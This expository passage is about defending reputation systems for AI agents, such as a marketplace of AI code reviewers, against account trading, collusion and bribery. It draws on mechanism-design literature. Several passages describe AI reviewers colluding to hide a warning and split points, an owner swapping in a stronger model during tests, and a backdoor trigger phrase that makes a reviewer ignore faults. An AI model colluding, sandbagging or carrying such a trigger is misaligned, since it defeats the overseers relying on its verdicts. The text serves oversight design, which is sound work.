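According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), leading vendors of identity systems for AI agents already treat "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement. They register every agent, tie it to a verified person or organisation and keep records of what it does. This lets an overseer keep a firm's agents from reviewing the firm's own code, and ban the firm instead of one account. It doesn't reveal a deal between two properly registered firms.

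Software is harder to identify. Developers often publish a model card, which describes a model's training and test results, but *AI Identity* (2026) points out that a card doesn't prove which model is running. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the operator's biometric data and treating the program code as part of the agent's identity. The agent would produce a cryptographic proof that the registered code had done the work, so an owner couldn't secretly substitute another program. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes fingerprinting both the model and its behaviour, because cloned or swapped agents can otherwise escape their reputations.

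Some developers want the opposite. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes agents that keep their identity, memory and unfinished work when their owner replaces the model or moves them to another server. This is convenient for a user who has spent months instructing an assistant, but the record an overseer sees may have been earned with a more capable model than the one the agent now uses.

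A sensible compromise lets the agent keep its name but suspends its privileges until it passes a new test. Suppose the overseer plants 20 faults in sample code and requires a reviewer to find at least 14. A reviewer that finds 80% of faults on average will pass about 91% of the time, while one that finds half will pass about 6%. A shorter test, with 10 faults and a pass mark of 7, would let the weaker reviewer pass about 17% of the time. The test measures ability but not honesty, and an owner could cheat by using a stronger model during the test. It also delays legitimate improvements, since every new model or change of instructions requires another test.

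An overseer can also limit how many accounts each controller may have. The ring of 21 accounts described earlier could rate its own members for about a dollar in fees. If each account needed a different verified person, the ring's organiser would have to recruit 20 others, and paying them $10 each would cost $200. That expense would hinder a small fraud much more than a large one. Weyl and colleagues point out the same weakness in systems that verify only that each account belongs to a unique human, because an attacker can always hire people who have no interest in taking part themselves.

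One proposal for absorbing the influence of rings that the overseer can't prove exist is to give less weight to voters that have a lot in common. Five reviewers that run on the same model and belong to the same trade association might count as two. This is fair even if the reviewers are honest, because they are likely to make the same mistakes. However, it gives agents a reason to hide what they have in common.

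These identity checks reduce privacy. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that the records auditors need can also be used to track an agent across services and build a detailed profile of its user. It recommends selective disclosure, in which an agent proves one fact, such as that it may read medical data, without revealing who it is. An overseer could similarly ask for proof that no two members of a panel share a controller. Verification also excludes people who lack the right documents or don't want to give them to a marketplace, and some of those people would have run good reviewers.

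### Rules that allow for coalitions

Two agents with verified owners and tested models can still make a deal. Economists have tried to write rules that make such deals unprofitable, such as arbitrage-free scoring for forecasters. The problem is hardest when the colluders act as one and pay each other freely. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) calls design under those conditions notoriously difficult and notes that researchers often simplify the problem by limiting the size of the coalition or the kind of deal.

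Any claim to have solved the problem should therefore state its limits. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (2026) provides a useful format. It defines a rule as (τ, B)-collusion-resistant if no coalition of up to τ agents can raise its members' total expected payoff by more than B, compared with following the rules. A scheme's designers might show that no pair can gain more than $5. This result would not cover groups of three, or gains that the calculation left out, such as those from a contract that depends on the verdict.

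#### Colluders who keep secrets from each other

Laffont and Martimort (1997), in *Collusion under Asymmetric Information*, found that an overseer can exploit the fact that colluding agents may still hide information from each other. In their model, a third party organises the coalition by asking members for their private information, telling them what to report and arranging side payments that add up to zero. Members join only if they expect to do at least as well as they would without the deal. The overseer's rules are *weakly collusion-proof* if the organiser can't improve on honest reporting.

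Like the overseer, the organiser cannot rely on members to be honest. A member may exaggerate its costs to get a larger share of the proceeds, so the organiser has to spend some of the proceeds on getting members to tell the truth. Laffont and Martimort showed that in their setting an overseer can prevent collusion without any loss if each agent's private information is unrelated to the others'. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) shows that prevention makes the outcome less efficient if the information is positively correlated.

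Che and Kim (2006), in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, generalised the earlier positive result. They promise the overseer a fixed payoff and leave the rest to the agents. For example, suppose a buyer wants one of two firms to run a security test. Each firm knows only its own cost, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $90. In an ordinary second-price auction, the lower bidder wins and receives the other's bid, so the buyer pays $60 on average if both firms bid honestly. But if one firm agrees to bid $90, the buyer pays $90.

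Under Che and Kim's rule, the buyer always pays $60. The higher bidder gets the money and must pay the lower bidder the lower bid to do the job. If the firms' costs are $30 and $60, their best bids are $55 and $65. The cheaper firm does the work for $55 and makes $25, and the other keeps $5. Whatever they bid, their combined profit is $60 minus the cost of the work. The cheaper firm already does the work, so colluding can't increase that profit.

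Che and Kim prove that an overseer loses nothing to collusion under a rule of this type if several conditions hold:

- The agents care only about their average payoff, not about risk.
- They agree to take part before they can collude, and can't leave afterwards. If the costs in the example were $75 and $84, the bids would be $70 and $73, and the firms would lose $5 and $10. They would rather walk away.
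- Their private information is unrelated. If it is correlated, there must be more than two agents and some further technical conditions must hold.

The method also extends to coalitions of only some of the agents, provided the overseer can identify at least two members and protect the outsiders, whom the coalition might otherwise exploit.

Two features of the model limit its use for oversight. First, it assumes the buyer knows what a completed job is worth to it. An overseer that asks whether code is safe doesn't know what approval is worth, because that depends on the faults the reviewers have found. Paying the reviewers a fixed total would limit the overseer's spending but wouldn't keep faults out of its software. Second, the theorem requires the coalition's side payments to at least balance on average, so it doesn't cover a vendor that brings in new money by paying for a false report.

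#### When agents can share what they know

AI agents may also share secrets more easily than firms do. They can show each other their records, and two agents with the same controller have no secrets from it. *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (2026) gives an example of the damage this can do. Three agents vote on a project that is equally likely to bring each agent a gain of 10 or a loss of 6. The project should go ahead if at least two would gain. If they report honestly, the mechanism's payments to each agent average zero.

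If the agents first tell each other the truth, they can all report a gain when the project should go ahead and all report a loss when it shouldn't. The decision is still right, but the mechanism now pays each agent 1 if the project goes ahead and 3 if it doesn't, so the overseer pays out 6 on average instead of nothing. The guarantee against collusion holds only if no agent can base its report on what another has privately learned.

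Credits may offer a way to avoid payments in money. *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (Csóka, 2025) builds on rules that protect each honest participant's payoff. It applies a collusion-proof version of them to repeated decisions about who gets a single item, and this version achieves at least 87.2% of the highest possible total benefit.

Some recent work on AI agents leaves out side payments between agents. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study agents whose goals and abilities the designer doesn't know. In their analysis of several agents, all rewards come from the designer. They test honesty only by whether one agent could gain by deviating alone.

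In one of their examples, restated for software, a release is equally likely to be safe or faulty. If it is safe, neither of two reviewers sees a warning, and if it is faulty, exactly one does. The designer cancels any wish the reviewers have to approve the release and makes them act on their combined reports, so only their scores matter. Scaled to whole numbers, the scores are 7 each if neither reports a warning. If only one does, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. A reviewer that sees a warning therefore does better to report it.

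But hiding the warning raises the other reviewer's score from 1 to 7. Suppose the two agree that whoever sees a warning will show it to the other, keep it out of the report and receive 4 points from the other in return. Both then approve a faulty release. The reviewer that hid the warning ends up with 11 points instead of 9, and the other with 3 instead of 1. Bergemann and colleagues don't claim that their rules prevent such deals, but an overseer who adopted the rules for agents with outside owners would need to prevent them.

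### Scores that are less worth buying

An overseer can also allow the trade but lower the price buyers would pay, most simply by letting scores fade over time. Suppose a high score earns its holder an extra $10 a month. If the score lasts two years, a buyer could pay up to $240 for it. If the extra income instead falls by 20% each month, it will never total more than $50. An honest agent can keep its score up by continuing to work.

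Fading deters buyers, but it also weakens the punishment for misconduct, because an agent has less to fear from losing a score worth $50 than one worth $240. It does not stop a buyer who wants to use the score today, steal from a client and leave.

Another way to limit the trade is to confine each score to one kind of task, as *AgentReputation* and *The Agent Economy* (2026) both propose. Fewer buyers will then want any given account. But splitting a record also makes each part easier to inflate. Suppose an agent needs 60 top ratings to raise its average to 90 on a single record. If that record is split evenly over six kinds of task, the agent needs only ten to reach the same average on the kind a client cares about.

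#### Audits that test present ability

Random audits target bought reputations more directly, because a bought score can't help an agent do the work. Xu, Chen and Whinston, in *Identity Management and Tradable Reputation*, model a market where agents sell products, trade reputations and go unpaid for any product that fails an audit. Unlike Tadelis, they find an equilibrium in which reputation perfectly separates good agents from bad ones, even though it is for sale. The overseer can audit less often if the reputation system is harsher, or use a milder system if it audits more often.

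Audits can let good reviewers outbid bad ones for a good name, as a rough calculation with Tadelis's market shows. In the earlier example, a bad reviewer gained 1.00 by buying a good name and a good reviewer gained only 0.60. Suppose clients audit a share of the work and don't pay for the failures they find. A bad reviewer always fails and a good one fails 20% of the time. If fees stay the same, auditing 50% of the work cuts the bad reviewer's gain to 0.50 and the good reviewer's to 0.54, so the good reviewer can bid more. The two gains are equal at an audit rate of about 45%. That is a lot of auditing, and it requires an overseer that can tell good work from bad.

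Auditing with planted faults takes less work than other audits because the overseer already knows the answer. Planted faults catch careless reviewers and buyers who can't do the job. They are much less useful against a reviewer that usually works well but has taken money to pass one particular release. The overseer needs someone else to examine the same release to catch that reviewer.

#### Points that pay out coins

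In *A Novel Framework for Reputation-Based Systems*, Esber and Kominers propose letting agents profit from a reputation without selling it. A token loses its value as a signal once holders can sell it, so they propose using two kinds. *Points* record good work and can't be transferred. Holders of points periodically receive *coins*, which they can trade.

The essay appeared on the website of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Esber invests in crypto projects and Kominers advises some. They support the design with arguments and examples but do not test it. Their reasoning about signals is still sound, and it applies to an overseer who needs both a record of careful work and a way to reward it.

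A payout formula that gives the same number of coins for every point avoids rewarding users for splitting or pooling their accounts. If coins instead equal the square root of an account's points, an account with 100 points gets 10 coins, but four accounts with 25 points each get 20 in total. Esber and Kominers warn that a formula of this shape encourages anonymous users to open many accounts. If the formula favours large holders, a group gains by putting all its work under one name.

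Coins also make points more valuable, so agents have more reason to buy accounts or ratings. If coins can buy challenges or votes, they cause the same problems as tradable credits. Like the official exchanges in games, the design moves the trade to a safer place, but it is safe only if the overseer doesn't mind who ends up with the coins. Computing time would be a suitable thing to sell for coins.

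### What each defence covers

The table compares these defences, together with stakes, limits on the flow of trust, and lock-ups.

| Defence | Moving a balance | Moving an account | Paying for conduct | Lending | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-transferable scores | Stops it | No effect | No effect | Stops loans of balances, not of accounts | No pooling or sale on departure |
| Verified controllers | Helps trace it | Hinders open sales, not shared keys | Keeps a firm from judging its own work | Little effect | Privacy and open entry |
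| New tests after a change | No effect | Removes unearned trust if the change comes to light | No effect | Same as for accounts | Delays to honest updates |
| Rules for coalitions | No effect | No effect | Limit deals within the assumed coalition | No effect | Strong assumptions |
| Fading scores | Lowers the price | Lowers the price | Little effect | Little effect | Weaker punishment |
| Scores for one task | Fewer buyers | Fewer buyers | Each score is easier to inflate | Fewer borrowers | Short records |
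| Random audits | No effect | Catch weak buyers | Catch some false verdicts | Catch weak borrowers | Someone must establish the truth |
| Points and coins | Confines it to coins | May raise the price | May raise the price | Confines loans of balances to coins | Coins can't safely buy influence |
| Stakes | No effect | Make theft by a buyer less profitable | Raise the price of a lie that may come to light | A lender can supply the stake | Tie up honest agents' money |
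| Flow limits | Little effect | Cap losses | Cap losses | Cap losses | Block some honest payments |
| Lock-ups | Slow it down | Little effect | No effect | Make short loans expensive | Tie up honest agents' money |

Paying for conduct is the hardest form of the trade to prevent. Audits and stakes are the most effective defences against it, but both depend on finding out later that a verdict was false.

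### A panel of code reviewers

Suppose a marketplace has 30 AI reviewers from different firms. Three of them examine each software release, and a reviewer earns five credits for every fault a human engineer confirms. The marketplace could combine several defences.

The marketplace would make credits non-transferable and let them expire after 90 days. A firm could spend them only on faster reviews of its own code and challenges to findings against it. The marketplace would judge a reviewer's ability by how well it found planted faults, not by its credit balance. For each confirmed fault, the marketplace would also take five credits from the firm that wrote the code. A coding firm and a reviewer could then gain no credits together by putting faults in the code for the reviewer to find. They also couldn't gain any by hiding a fault, because the reviewer would miss out on the same five credits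 that the firm saved.

It would verify the firm behind each reviewer and run the reviewers on its own servers, so an owner couldn't swap the model or dictate a verdict at the last moment. If the model, instructions or owner changed, the reviewer would have to take a new test with 20 planted faults.

Finally, it would draw each panel at random, keep the names secret until the verdict, and block a release if any reviewer found a fault that the engineer confirmed. If a vendor had bought half of the 30 reviewers, only about 11% of panels would consist entirely of bought reviewers. If a majority of the panel could approve a release, the vendor would control half of all panels. The stricter rule takes more of the engineer's time, because the engineer must check every false alarm.

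These measures would stop the sale of balances and make the sale or loan of accounts much less useful. A firm with spare credits could still submit another firm's code as its own for a fee, but the buyer would gain little more than a better place in the queue. Bribery over a valuable release would remain a serious danger. Suppose a vendor gains $10,000 if a faulty release gets through, and a second review, which always finds the fault, takes place with probability a. If L is the total that the vendor and the bribed reviewers lose when they are caught, their joint expected gain is

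(1 − a) × $10,000 − a × L.

L has to be at least $190,000 to remove the gain if the marketplace repeats 5% of reviews, but only $10,000 if it repeats half of them. It therefore makes sense to spend most of the auditing budget on the releases that are worth most to their vendors, although the marketplace may not know which those are.

An owner who couldn't interfere with a live review could still rig the reviewer beforehand, by writing its instructions or training its model so that it ignored faults in any file containing a certain harmless-looking phrase. The reviewer would pass every test with planted faults, because the test files wouldn't contain the phrase. The owner could then sell the phrase to any number of vendors. A second review by a model from another supplier might catch the faults, unless that supplier had sold the same phrase. The marketplace also has no defence against a reviewer's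 owner who learns of a serious fault and sells that information to a hacker for more than the value of five credits.
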